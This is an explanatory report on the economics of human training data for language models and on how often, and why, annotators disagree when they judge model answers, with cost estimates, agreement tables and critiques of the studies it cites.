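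Developers also have to pay for these tasks because few of them exist ready-made. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) contrast this with pretraining, for which developers had the whole internet. Code is a partial exception. The makers of SWE-rebench, a collection of programming problems, started with 450,000 proposed changes to public software projects and automatically extracted 21,336 tasks that existing tests could grade. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from the same kind of source to train V3.2. Buying that many at $200 to $2,000 each would have cost about $5 million to $49 million. No similar public archive exists for legal advice or financial analysis.

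Developers still buy demonstrations. The contractors Kourabi and Patel describe often write an expected solution along with the task. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees saw growing demand for demonstrations of how to use software tools, and a founder said that developers behind the leaders tended to prefer demonstrations because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to run. Demonstrations also make sense where people can produce a good answer but can't reliably grade one.

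### What the vendors take in

Mercor's accounts are the clearest evidence of how fast spending has grown. The company took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models (large general-purpose models), according to a report by The Information summarised in 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. About two thirds of this revenue went to contractors. According to Sacra, the half-year total was about 70% more than Mercor took in during all of 2025.

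The larger figures in the press are annualised, meaning a recent month's figure is multiplied by twelve. *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (Lazarus, 2026) reports Mercor's claim of $2 billion, or about $167 million a month. Sacra estimates $3 billion for the end of October. Mercor's chief executive says in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that investors valued the company at $20 billion in November.

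Figures for its competitors are less certain. Kourabi and Patel put Surge AI at close to $1 billion a year in early 2026. They also say that several AI developers mostly stopped using Scale AI after Meta absorbed much of it, because they didn't want Meta to see what data they were asking for.

Vendors' revenue doesn't include all of developers' spending on human data. OpenAI spends more on data than Anthropic and many other developers, according to Kourabi and Patel, and is building its own team to avoid paying vendors' margins. Anthropic buys from more than a dozen environment companies and is often a new company's first customer. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks, and someone would have to check each one.

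Foody argues that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models improve. Mercor's sales so far support him, but he has a commercial interest in the claim because his company sells that knowledge. Mercor expects foundation-model developers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, with the rest coming from AI start-ups and ordinary businesses.

### Does human data cost more than compute?

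In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues said that the human data and further training for InstructGPT, including experiments, cost a fraction of what it had cost to pretrain GPT-3.

Zhu and Kang argue in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that human data now probably costs more than computing. They compared the estimated 2024 revenue of major labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, with the computing costs of the final training runs for leading models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3. Total labelling revenue was about 3.1 times the total computing cost.

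The two totals don't cover the same things. Labelling companies also serve customers who don't build language models, such as makers of self-driving cars, and their annual revenue includes payments for data used in experiments and in models that were never released. Zhu and Kang say in their footnotes that the computing total excludes such experiments and the cost of building data centres. The research before a final run can cost much more than the run itself.

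The revenue figures could also be too low. Zhu and Kang quote a report that Scale AI earned about $870 million in 2024, while Kourabi and Patel put it above $1.4 billion. With the higher figure, the ratio would exceed 3.1.

Their growth estimate is much weaker. They report that labelling costs rose 88-fold between 2023 and 2024 while computing costs rose 1.3-fold, but they acknowledge that Mercor largely drives the result. By Sacra's figures, Mercor had only $1 million in annualised revenue at the end of 2023, so almost any success would have produced an enormous multiple. The 88-fold figure also can't describe the industry's total revenue. If Scale AI alone took in $870 million in 2024, an 88-fold rise would mean that these companies together earned about $10 million in 2023, which is implausibly low.

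Zhu and Kang also examine two models whose makers published their training costs. SkyRL-SQL, which turns questions into database queries, needed $360 of computing and 600 examples. MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model, needed about $500,000 of computing for reinforcement learning on about 140,000 examples. At $100 per example, the data would cost 167 times as much as the computing for SkyRL-SQL and 28 times as much for MiniMax-M1. Even at $10 per example, the data would cost about 17 times as much for SkyRL-SQL and about 3 times as much for MiniMax-M1.

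But the $100 is an assumption about the cost of human labelling, not what either team paid. The computing figures also exclude the cost of pretraining the models the teams started from. That is reasonable for a small team that downloads a free pretrained model. For such a team, human data could easily be the largest expense.

For the biggest developers, however, the evidence suggests that computing costs more than human data. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend around $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026, roughly twice as much as in 2025. Mercor's annualised revenue from all its customers at the end of October was less than a sixth of that. Adding Surge AI's $1 billion brings the total to about a fifth. Other vendors and in-house teams would raise it further, but together they would have to be several times the size of Mercor for the total to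 match OpenAI's computing budget alone. The $1 billion that Anthropic has discussed spending on environments is also small by comparison, even allowing for Anthropic's smaller size.

### The case for expensive tasks

High spending on compute may justify paying more for data, even if compute is already the larger expense. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that the two are complements, so spending heavily on one while neglecting the other wastes most of the money. A developer that runs thousands of dollars' worth of attempts on a badly made $100 task has saved very little by buying a cheap task and may learn nothing from the attempts.

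Their arithmetic starts with the length of an attempt. They expected attempts to average about 500,000 tokens within a year, up from about 100,000 in August 2025. They price these at $15 per million tokens, which is what the AI company xAI charged customers for Grok 4's output. With 64 attempts per task, the cost of one training run is:

500,000 × 64 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480 per task

They calculated a figure of $2,400 over a task's lifetime, assuming that a developer uses each task in five runs. With attempts of 100,000 tokens, the same calculation gives $480, so they thought it was already inefficient to spend much less than $500 per task. They predicted that developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task.

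All three work at Mechanize, which builds tasks of this kind and would benefit if buyers agreed with them. Their $15 per million tokens is also a retail price. They defend it as the income a developer gives up by training instead of serving customers, but the real cost is lower if some of the machines would otherwise be idle. At $5 per million tokens, the lifetime figure falls to $800.

The main point holds even with a lower estimate, because it depends only on compute per task being large. But it doesn't establish how much quality an extra dollar buys, or that spending on tasks should rise in step with spending on compute. Only the highest prices that Barber and Denain heard reach the low end of the prediction. A task at $200 to $2,000 costs 8% to 83% as much as the $2,400 of compute, so compute is still the larger expense on Mechanize's own numbers.

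### What it would cost to pay for pretraining text

All these comparisons leave out pretraining text, most of which developers took from the web for free. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimate what it would cost to pay people to write an equal amount of text from scratch.

They assume a writing speed of 30 words a minute, a slow typing speed that leaves almost no time for thought, and a wage of $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. A thousand words then costs:

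1,000 / (30 × 60) × $3.85 ≈ $2.14

A novel would cost $150, and a trillion words about $2.1 billion. At this rate, the data for each of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024 would have cost at least ten times as much as the training. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4 and about 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, which was unusually cheap to train.

Kandpal and Raffel deliberately chose assumptions that give a low estimate. At this rate the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560, while its publisher spent $32 million on the fifteenth edition, not counting printing. Under the same assumptions, their own paper would have taken two hours to write, but they report that it took considerably longer.

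A replacement cost isn't a market price, because no developer would commission a billion forum posts at any wage, and a writer can license the same text to several developers, each paying part of the cost. The estimate also ignores quality, so it doesn't show which text is worth buying. Kandpal and Raffel use it to argue that the people who wrote the data deserve compensation, which is a moral claim as well as an economic one. They find that paying even these wages would cost eight out of ten organisations more than 10% of annual revenue, and three of the ten more than their entire annual revenue.

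Carefully written answers would cost far more per word. If each accepted answer cost $10.40, as in the earlier example, and had 200 words, a trillion words would cost $52 billion. A million such answers would cost about $10 million, which a large developer could easily afford.

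## How often annotators give the same answer

A label is usually one person's opinion, regardless of its price. Two people who judge the same pair of model answers typically agree about three-quarters of the time.

### Agreement on the same items

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked contractors from Scale AI to pick the most positive of four story continuations in one task and the best of four summaries of a Reddit post in another. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, but with the contractors only 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries. Guessing would give 25% agreement. The contractors' work was hard to check because even people who understood the task in the same way often disagreed.

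In OpenAI's next summarisation project, contractors compared two summaries at a time, and Stiennon and colleagues supervised them much more closely. The researchers agreed with the contractors on 77% of comparisons and with each other on 73%. The standard errors are 2 and 4 points, so the difference could easily be chance. For InstructGPT, the contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, whom OpenAI hired without the screening test and used only for evaluation, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time.

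In *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025), three PhD students compared 300 pairs of model answers in Chinese, with ties allowed. Any two students agreed on 77% to 80% of the pairs. *TaP* gives 60–75% as the usual range in earlier work, including InstructGPT and Anthropic's 2022 preference data.

Nvidia's HelpSteer preference datasets record which answer annotators prefer and how strongly. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five people labelled each pair on a six-step scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". Agreement on the original labels was 0.489, measured by a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements much more heavily than small ones. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.890 for a larger dataset of about 40,000 comparisons, but this was calculated after removing the labels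 and items with the most disagreement. In the earlier *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), annotators rated single answers instead of comparing them, and the weighted kappa for helpfulness was initially 0.465.

Results from 2026 vary just as much. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators followed a fixed procedure to compare 100 pairs of model outputs, choosing among four labels, including two kinds of tie. All three chose the same label for 70 pairs, two agreed on 25, and all three differed on 5, so any two annotators agreed 78% of the time on average. People comparing AI-generated research ideas for *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) gave exactly the same verdict only 44% of the time. For *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated emotional-support answers. Their weighted kappa was 0.80 for how soothing an answer was but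 only 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64) for a quality called "Endorse".

| Study | Task | Annotators | Options | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | best continuation or summary | researchers with each other | 4 | about 60% |
| Ziegler and colleagues | best continuation | researchers with contractors | 4 | 38% |
| Ziegler and colleagues | best summary | researchers with contractors | 4 | 46% |
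| Stiennon and colleagues | better summary | researchers with each other | 2 | 73% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | better summary | researchers with contractors | 2 | 77% |
| InstructGPT | better answer | contractors who made training data | 2 | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT | better answer | contractors used only for evaluation | 2 | 77.3% |
| Jin and colleagues | better answer in Chinese | 3 PhD students | 2 and a tie | 77–80% |
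| *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* | comparing outputs by a fixed procedure | 3 annotators | 4 | 78%; kappa 0.71 |
| *Distill, Debate, Discover* | better research idea | human evaluators | 2 and a tie | 44% |
| *What Users Cannot See* | rating emotional support | 2 experts | rating scale | weighted kappa 0.40–0.80 |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | rating helpfulness | about 1,000 annotators | 5 | weighted kappa 0.465 at first, 0.791 after filtering |
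| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2-Preference | better answer, and by how much | 3–5 per pair | 6 | weighted kappa 0.489 at first, 0.878 after filtering |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer3 | better answer, and by how much | 3–5 per pair | 6 | weighted kappa 0.890 after filtering |

### Why the figures can't be ranked

The more options there are, the less often people agree by chance. If two options each win half the time, the InstructGPT figures of 72.6% and 77.3% convert to kappas of about 0.45 and 0.55. With four equally popular options, chance agreement is 25%, so the 60% agreement among the 2019 researchers gives a kappa of (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.75 ≈ 0.47. By kappa, the researchers agreed about as well as the InstructGPT contractors, despite the lower raw percentage. Agreement between researchers and contractors in 2019 was low by either measure, with kappas of about 0.17 for sentiment and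 0.28 for summaries.

Ties make the percentages harder still to compare. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, people gave the same verdict on 44% of comparisons and opposite verdicts on only 10%. In the remaining 46%, one person called a tie and the other picked a winner. If none of the matching verdicts were ties, the same judgements could produce any of four agreement rates:

- 44%, counting only exact matches
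- 67%, if people had to choose and broke their ties at random
- 81%, leaving out every comparison in which someone called a tie
- 90%, counting only opposite verdicts as disagreements

Annotators also differ in how often they call a tie. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, one annotator never called a tie and another called one in 25.7% of comparisons. The HelpSteer2-Preference team didn't offer a tie option because they wanted annotators to look harder for small differences. Almost every pair therefore gets a winner, but some of those choices will be close to guesses.

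Some pairs are also much easier to judge than others. Many of the options in the 2019 study came from the same model and were very similar. Jin and colleagues used answers from 65 models, the largest with several hundred times as many parameters as the smallest, and deliberately chose answers that differed from each other. This probably made their pairs easier to judge. The three students also had similar backgrounds, since all were native Chinese speakers with research interests in computer science.

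Kappa doesn't solve this problem, and it can be low simply because nearly every item should get the same label. Coherence in HelpSteer2 is a likely example. The average answer scored 3.64 out of 4, so annotators had few differences to agree on, and the weighted kappa was only 0.428 even after filtering.

Researchers can also raise agreement by selecting annotators. Stiennon and colleagues kept the contractors who agreed with them often enough, so the 77% partly reflects that selection. But screening doesn't always raise agreement. The InstructGPT contractors who had passed a screening test agreed with each other less often than those who hadn't taken one, perhaps because the test also covered other skills, such as spotting sensitive text.

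### How filtering raises agreement

HelpSteer2-Preference reports agreement before and after each step of filtering. The first step kept the three labels closest to each other for each pair and removed the pair if even those were more than two points apart, which raised the weighted kappa from 0.489 to 0.843. The second step removed the 22% of pairs whose average preference rounded to zero, which raised kappa to 0.878.

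Keeping only the three closest labels raises agreement even when annotators choose at random. If five people each toss a coin to choose between two answers, at least three will choose the same one, so the three closest labels always match and agreement rises from about 50% to 100%. The effect on HelpSteer2-Preference must have been smaller, because it used a six-step scale and sometimes had only three annotators per pair, but it still raises agreement.

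For the original HelpSteer2 ratings, the vendor clarified the instructions, had people review every annotation at least twice and removed annotators who consistently disagreed with others. The weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706, and to 0.791 after Nvidia removed about another 10% of the samples. The clearer instructions may well have helped, but the published figures don't separate their effect from that of the filtering. Nvidia paid for roughly two annotations for every one that reached the final dataset.

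This filtering may be a sensible way to make training data. Wang and colleagues wanted to remove noisy labels, and they acknowledge that some of the disagreement came from subjective differences between annotators. But the kappa of 0.89 after filtering covers only the labels that were kept, so the 0.489 for the original HelpSteer2-Preference labels is a better guide to how often people agree. Even when weighted kappa is high, annotators can disagree about which response is better. If one slightly prefers response 1 and another slightly prefers response 2, the penalty is small because the two labels are close together on the scale.

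### Asking the same person twice

People disagree partly because each would sometimes answer differently on another day. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested this with participants who compared answers to their own past ChatGPT questions. One answer in each pair drew on stored information about the participant and the other didn't. Ten participants came back after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

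They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of the 75 comparisons, or 68%. When they had originally called one answer "much better", they repeated the choice 74% of the time, compared with 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The difference is plausible but uncertain, because the 59% comes from only 29 comparisons. The scale also included "about the same", so some of the changes may have been to a tie instead of to the other answer. The researchers considered the slight preferences too inconsistent to use and tested their reward model only on the strong ones.

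A 68% repeat rate is compatible with having a real preference. Suppose someone picks answer A with probability p each time, and the two choices are independent. The chance that they choose the same answer twice is:

p² + (1 − p)²

Suppose an annotator has an 80% chance of choosing A over B each time they are asked. If their choices are independent, they will give the same answer twice only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), so they will contradict themselves on about a third of repeats. Two annotators who both have this leaning will also agree with each other only 68% of the time, even though they have the same preferences.

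Two annotators with different leanings agree with each other less often, on average, than they repeat their own choices. If one picks A with probability p and the other with probability q, the chance that they agree is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which is (p − q)² below the average of their repeat rates. For example, if Ana picks A 90% of the time and Ben picks it 30% of the time, they repeat their own choices 82% and 58% of the time, an average of 70%, but agree with each other only 34% of the time. The 36-point gap is (0.9 − 0.3)².

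A project therefore needs both measurements to tell inconsistent annotators from those who have consistent but different preferences. The ChatGPT study can't measure agreement between annotators, because each participant judged answers to their own questions. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports both measurements, although its annotators rated how similar two answers were, not which was better. Annotators agreed little on similarity of meaning, with a score of 0.329 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance. Yet individual annotators gave highly stable ratings when they saw the same pairs again after a long delay and in reversed order. This suggests that much of the disagreement came from differences in how people used the scale or understood similarity.

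Repeating questions to check an annotator's consistency is cheap. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) suggests repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. In its example, 500 repeats at $0.50 each add $250 to a $5,000 project. With 20 repeats, the standard error for someone who is 80% consistent is about 9 percentage points. That is precise enough to identify a person answering at random, but not to rank careful annotators.

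### Do inconsistent raters change 18.6% of harm labels?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that for 18.6% of prompts, removing inconsistent annotators changes whether the majority judges the prompt harmful. They used *PluriHarms*, a dataset by Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) in which 100 people each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

No one rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers measured each person's consistency across prompts on the same theme. They used language models to sort the prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy. For each person and theme, they divided the variance of the person's ratings within the theme by the variance expected from a random selection of that person's ratings. They counted a low ratio as consistent.

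But prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, because Li and colleagues had a model write versions of each request ranging from benign to clearly harmful. A careful rater might give five prompts about privacy scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Someone who gives all five a 90 would look more consistent, as long as their ratings on other themes vary. The measure may therefore rate people who judge by topic as more consistent than those who judge each request on its details.

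Raters who counted as more consistent gave higher harm ratings, with a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average rating. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters are more permissive. However, part of this correlation could also arise because raters who treat a whole theme as dangerous tend to look both strict and consistent.

The appendix gives smaller numbers than the headline. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters, instead of from everyone, changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%). Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts. These add up to 28, or 18.7%, so the headline figure may be the sum of the two, but this is a guess. The comparison also lacks a randomly chosen half of the raters,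 which would show how many verdicts change just because the pool is different.

The prompts also make changes more likely. Li and colleagues wanted to study disagreement, so they took 64% of their prompts from the middle three of eleven levels of harm. A small shift in ratings can move a borderline prompt across the threshold of 50. The 18.6% figure therefore shouldn't be applied to ordinary preference data or read as the share of harm labels that are wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues say they don't know whether removing these raters would produce a better reward model.

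Their more direct tests still show that some ratings are unstable. They compared each person's ratings of three pairs of prompts, with each pair making the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in the other. However, some raters may have seen a real difference between the prompts. Only one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the average ratings of the two reactor prompts differed by 15 points.

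The researchers also looked for identical items in PRISM, an earlier dataset in which people scored model answers from 1 to 100. They found 44 cases in which someone had given the same answer scores at least 15 points apart. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers selected cases with large differences, so these examples don't show how common such ratings are.

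### What agreement can't show

Annotators can agree because they all use the same poor shortcut. In their 2019 summarisation task, Ziegler and colleagues told contractors to penalise inaccurate summaries but not copied ones. A sentence copied from the original is usually accurate, so contractors could judge a summary quickly by checking whether it was copied. The researchers suspected that some did this. The trained models mostly copied whole sentences, and the contractors preferred the results to summaries written by people. More contractors using this shortcut would have raised agreement and made the reward model more confident in it.

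Agreement with the researchers has a similar weakness, because it shows only that the contractors have learned the researchers' standard. Stiennon and colleagues say that judging a summary involves an arbitrary decision about how much detail is worth the extra length. One person may prefer a short summary and another a fuller one without either being wrong.

Annotators can be individually consistent and still be answering different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of annotators who must choose the more "helpful" answer. One may take the word to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each could make the same choices every time and still regularly disagree with the other.

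## Why annotators disagree about the right answer

An agreement rate doesn't show why two people chose differently. To find out, researchers have to look at the disputed items themselves.

### One question with two correct dates

*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives "When did Malaysia become independent?" as an example of a question with two answers. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore.

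Suppose a developer asks annotators to choose the better of two answers to a question about when Malaysia became independent. Answer A says 1957 and answer B says 1963. Aisha, who grew up in Kuala Lumpur, takes the question to be about the end of British rule there and picks A. Daniel, from Sabah, takes "Malaysia" to mean the present country, which didn't exist in 1957, and picks B. Both know the history and have read carefully. If a third annotator sides with Aisha, the dataset records 1957 as the better answer, and a reward model trained on it learns to score 1963 lower. An answer that gave both dates would probably have satisfied everyone, but the annotators could only choose between A and B.

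If the question were "In what year did the Federation of Malaya become independent?", A would be right and anyone who picked B would have made a mistake. The developer could look up the date and correct the label without overruling anyone's opinion.

Looking up facts doesn't resolve disagreements that come from different values. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 49% supported privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous peoples) and 48% preferred equal treatment regardless of race and religion. Two annotators comparing an essay for each side could agree on every fact and still prefer different essays, even if the question were more precise.

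Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians to judge model answers to prompts where cultural or regional background might matter. Three people saw each prompt with three answers and could accept as many as they liked. On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two answers were acceptable to two or more people. A dataset that kept only the most popular answer to each of those prompts would have lost the other acceptable ones.

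The 79% figure mostly reflects how lenient the participants were. They accepted 65% of the answers they saw. If each person had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The figure therefore shows that most answers were good enough for most people, but not that different answers appealed to people from different backgrounds. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of that, and some refer to local or cultural considerations.

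### Ten causes of disagreement

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines disputed comparisons in two datasets that consist mainly of real users' requests. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs of answers and said whether the better answer was significantly or only slightly better. HelpSteer2, the Nvidia dataset, has about 12,000 pairs, with three to five annotators scoring each answer from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues worked out each annotator's preference from the difference between the two scores. They also put back the items with the most disagreement, which Nvidia had left out of its main release.

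The researchers counted a pair of answers as disputed if annotators disagreed about which was better and at least one had a significant preference. Disputed pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. The researchers read 100 of them from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement, grouped into four classes.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | the prompt has more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
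| Response style | length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | how much knowledge the answer assumes | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | what the model says it can't do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | one answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
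| Refusals | both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | false statements or other faults in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to about 160% because a pair can have several causes. The refusal rows also seem to overlap, since two describe why a model refused and the other two describe which answers were refusals.

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. For example, one user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer discussed style, personal preference and other considerations in 356 words, while the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. A reader may prefer the longer answer for help deciding or the shorter one for a quick reply. Taste mattered more for creative requests, such as a recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky". Safety was at issue when a user asked about acceptable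 ways to physically discipline a pet, and one answer said there were none while the other listed some.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than 75% of disagreements come from differences in people's preferences and interpretations, which is consistent with the 14% and 24% they attribute to errors. But those are errors in the models' answers that some annotators missed or thought unimportant. The researchers have no category for annotators who hurried or clicked the wrong button, because that leaves no trace in the text. They had to infer the causes from the items, and a pair that someone judged carelessly will usually also contain two answers of different lengths, which could be mistaken for the cause. The researchers also differed among themselves. When three of them labelled the causes of 50 more disputed pairs from each dataset, their kappas were just under 0.6.

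Some disagreement comes from carelessness and changes of mind, which are common enough to matter. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a 2025 study by Abercrombie and colleagues in which individual annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If preference judgements are similar, some of the people who disagreed about the necklace answers would have chosen differently a week later. The 75% is therefore better read as the share of disputed pairs where annotators had a plausible reason to disagree, whether or not that reason caused the disagreement.

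### Reward models miss the difference between a split and a consensus

Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on both datasets, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They trained some on the majority's choice for each pair and others on every individual label. For new pairs, they measured the probability each reward model assigned to its preferred answer winning.

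| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agreed on a winner | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Most annotators called a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Annotators disagreed | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Annotators strongly preferred opposite answers | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

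On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels was as confident about disputed pairs as about pairs annotators agreed on. It was most confident when people strongly preferred opposite answers. This is partly because a three-to-one vote and a unanimous vote produce the same training example, so the labels don't show the model which pairs were disputed.

Training on every label keeps that information, but it mostly made the models less confident about everything. The usual reward model also cannot properly represent divided opinion, because it gives each answer a single score. Two equal scores could mean that nobody minds which answer they get, or that half of people strongly prefer one answer and half strongly prefer the other.

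Zhang and colleagues tried a reward model that predicts two numbers for each answer: its average rating and how much people's ratings will vary. They measured how often a model could tell which of two pairs of answers was disputed, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Standard reward models were right 44% to 49% of the time. The new model was right 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2. A version that predicted the full spread of 1-to-5 scores reached 65% on HelpSteer2, which is still too low to trust for any single pair. The two-number model predicted individual preferences as accurately as the standard models did.

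Language models used as judges had the same problem. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs on which people disagreed and 73% of those on which they agreed.

### Item, annotator or task format?

Disagreement might depend mostly on the item, on who judges it, or on how the developer asks. To separate these factors, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 computer science graduate students label the same 720 items from Anthropic's preference data in two formats. Two students judged each item. Half the items came from the helpfulness data and half from the harmlessness data.

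In one format, the students saw a single answer and rated its quality from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw two answers, chose the better one or neither, and said how large the difference was. They did the two tasks at different times, with the items in a new order. The instructions didn't define quality, so that students would use their own judgement.

Overall agreement was similar, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for comparisons. This is evidence against the common belief that comparisons are more reliable. However, the students disagreed about mostly different items in the two formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if its two labels were at least three points apart, which was true of about 10% of items for ratings and 13% for comparisons. The overlap between the two sets of ambiguous items was 0.25, on a scale from 0 (no items in common) to 1 (identical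 sets). Two unrelated sets of these sizes would overlap by about 0.11, so some items seem harder than others, but only to a limited extent.

Individual students were also inconsistent. The preference implied by a student's ratings matched their direct choice only 60% of the time, counting "neither" as a separate option.

Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the item. Their experiment can't quite establish this, because nobody did the same format twice. People also change their answers when the format stays the same, as the ChatGPT users who judged the same pairs twice often did. Ordinary inconsistency could therefore explain much of the apparent effect of format.

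The experiment provides even less evidence about the choice of annotators. The same students did both tasks, and Dsouza and Kovatchev replaced them only with language models of at most 8 billion parameters. When the researchers inferred preferences from the probability each model assigned to the answers, the models mostly agreed closely with each other. But the items they disagreed about were almost never those that divided the students, with an overlap below 0.07. Disagreement between small models is therefore a poor guide to which items people will dispute. It remains unknown whether a different group of people would have disagreed about the same items.

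Which items in a dataset are disputed depends on whether annotators rate responses or compare them. A developer who removes disputed items from ratings will therefore discard a largely different set than one who removes them from comparisons.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Experts don't necessarily agree with one another more than other annotators do, even though they should make fewer mistakes. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 answers from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 to invented messages about mental health. They used eight five-point scales, with a written description of each score. Beforehand, they spent 90 minutes going through the scales and discussing practice ratings.

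The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the answers. The correlation ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight scales, below the 0.40 usually required for even fair reliability.

The lowest figure was for boundaries, meaning how clearly an answer acknowledged the limits of an AI model. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. Another gave 170 answers a 4, and the first had given 163 of those a 2. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist said they gave high marks only if the model explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

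Each psychiatrist also described a broader clinical outlook. One looked first for anything that could hurt the user. The second cared most about whether an answer would lead the user to seek help, and pointed out that a safe but cold reply might make them close the chat. The third put more weight on the user's culture and circumstances. If one psychiatrist rates an answer 2 and another rates it 4, the average is 3, which neither would defend. Jafari and colleagues therefore argue that averaging is a policy choice, not a neutral calculation. The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers on hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, where a bad answer could do serious harm, and least about answers on ADHD.

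With only three raters, the study can't distinguish a school of thought from one person's habits. No one rated an answer twice, so some of the disagreement could be inconsistency, but for boundaries, 163 out of 170 is far too regular for inconsistency to be the main explanation. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of which end of the harm scales is worse, so those ratings are hard to interpret.

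Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training or discussion would have helped, because one psychiatrist would have had to give up a defensible view. A different rubric might have helped more. All three psychiatrists would probably have given nearly the same answers on two yes-or-no criteria, "says that it is an AI" and "suggests professional help". They would still have disagreed about how many points each criterion deserved, but the developer would have known what the disagreement was about.

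### Mistakes in expert answer keys

Experts disagree for different reasons when a question has a correct answer. GPQA is a set of very difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which experts wrote to test AI models. According to an undated post by one of its creators on an NYU website, other experts in the same field chose the question writer's answer 65% of the time. In a quarter of the remaining cases, the answering expert's comments showed that they had made a mistake. Counting those cases as agreement raises the figure to 74%. The other 26% could involve faulty questions or further mistakes by the people answering them.

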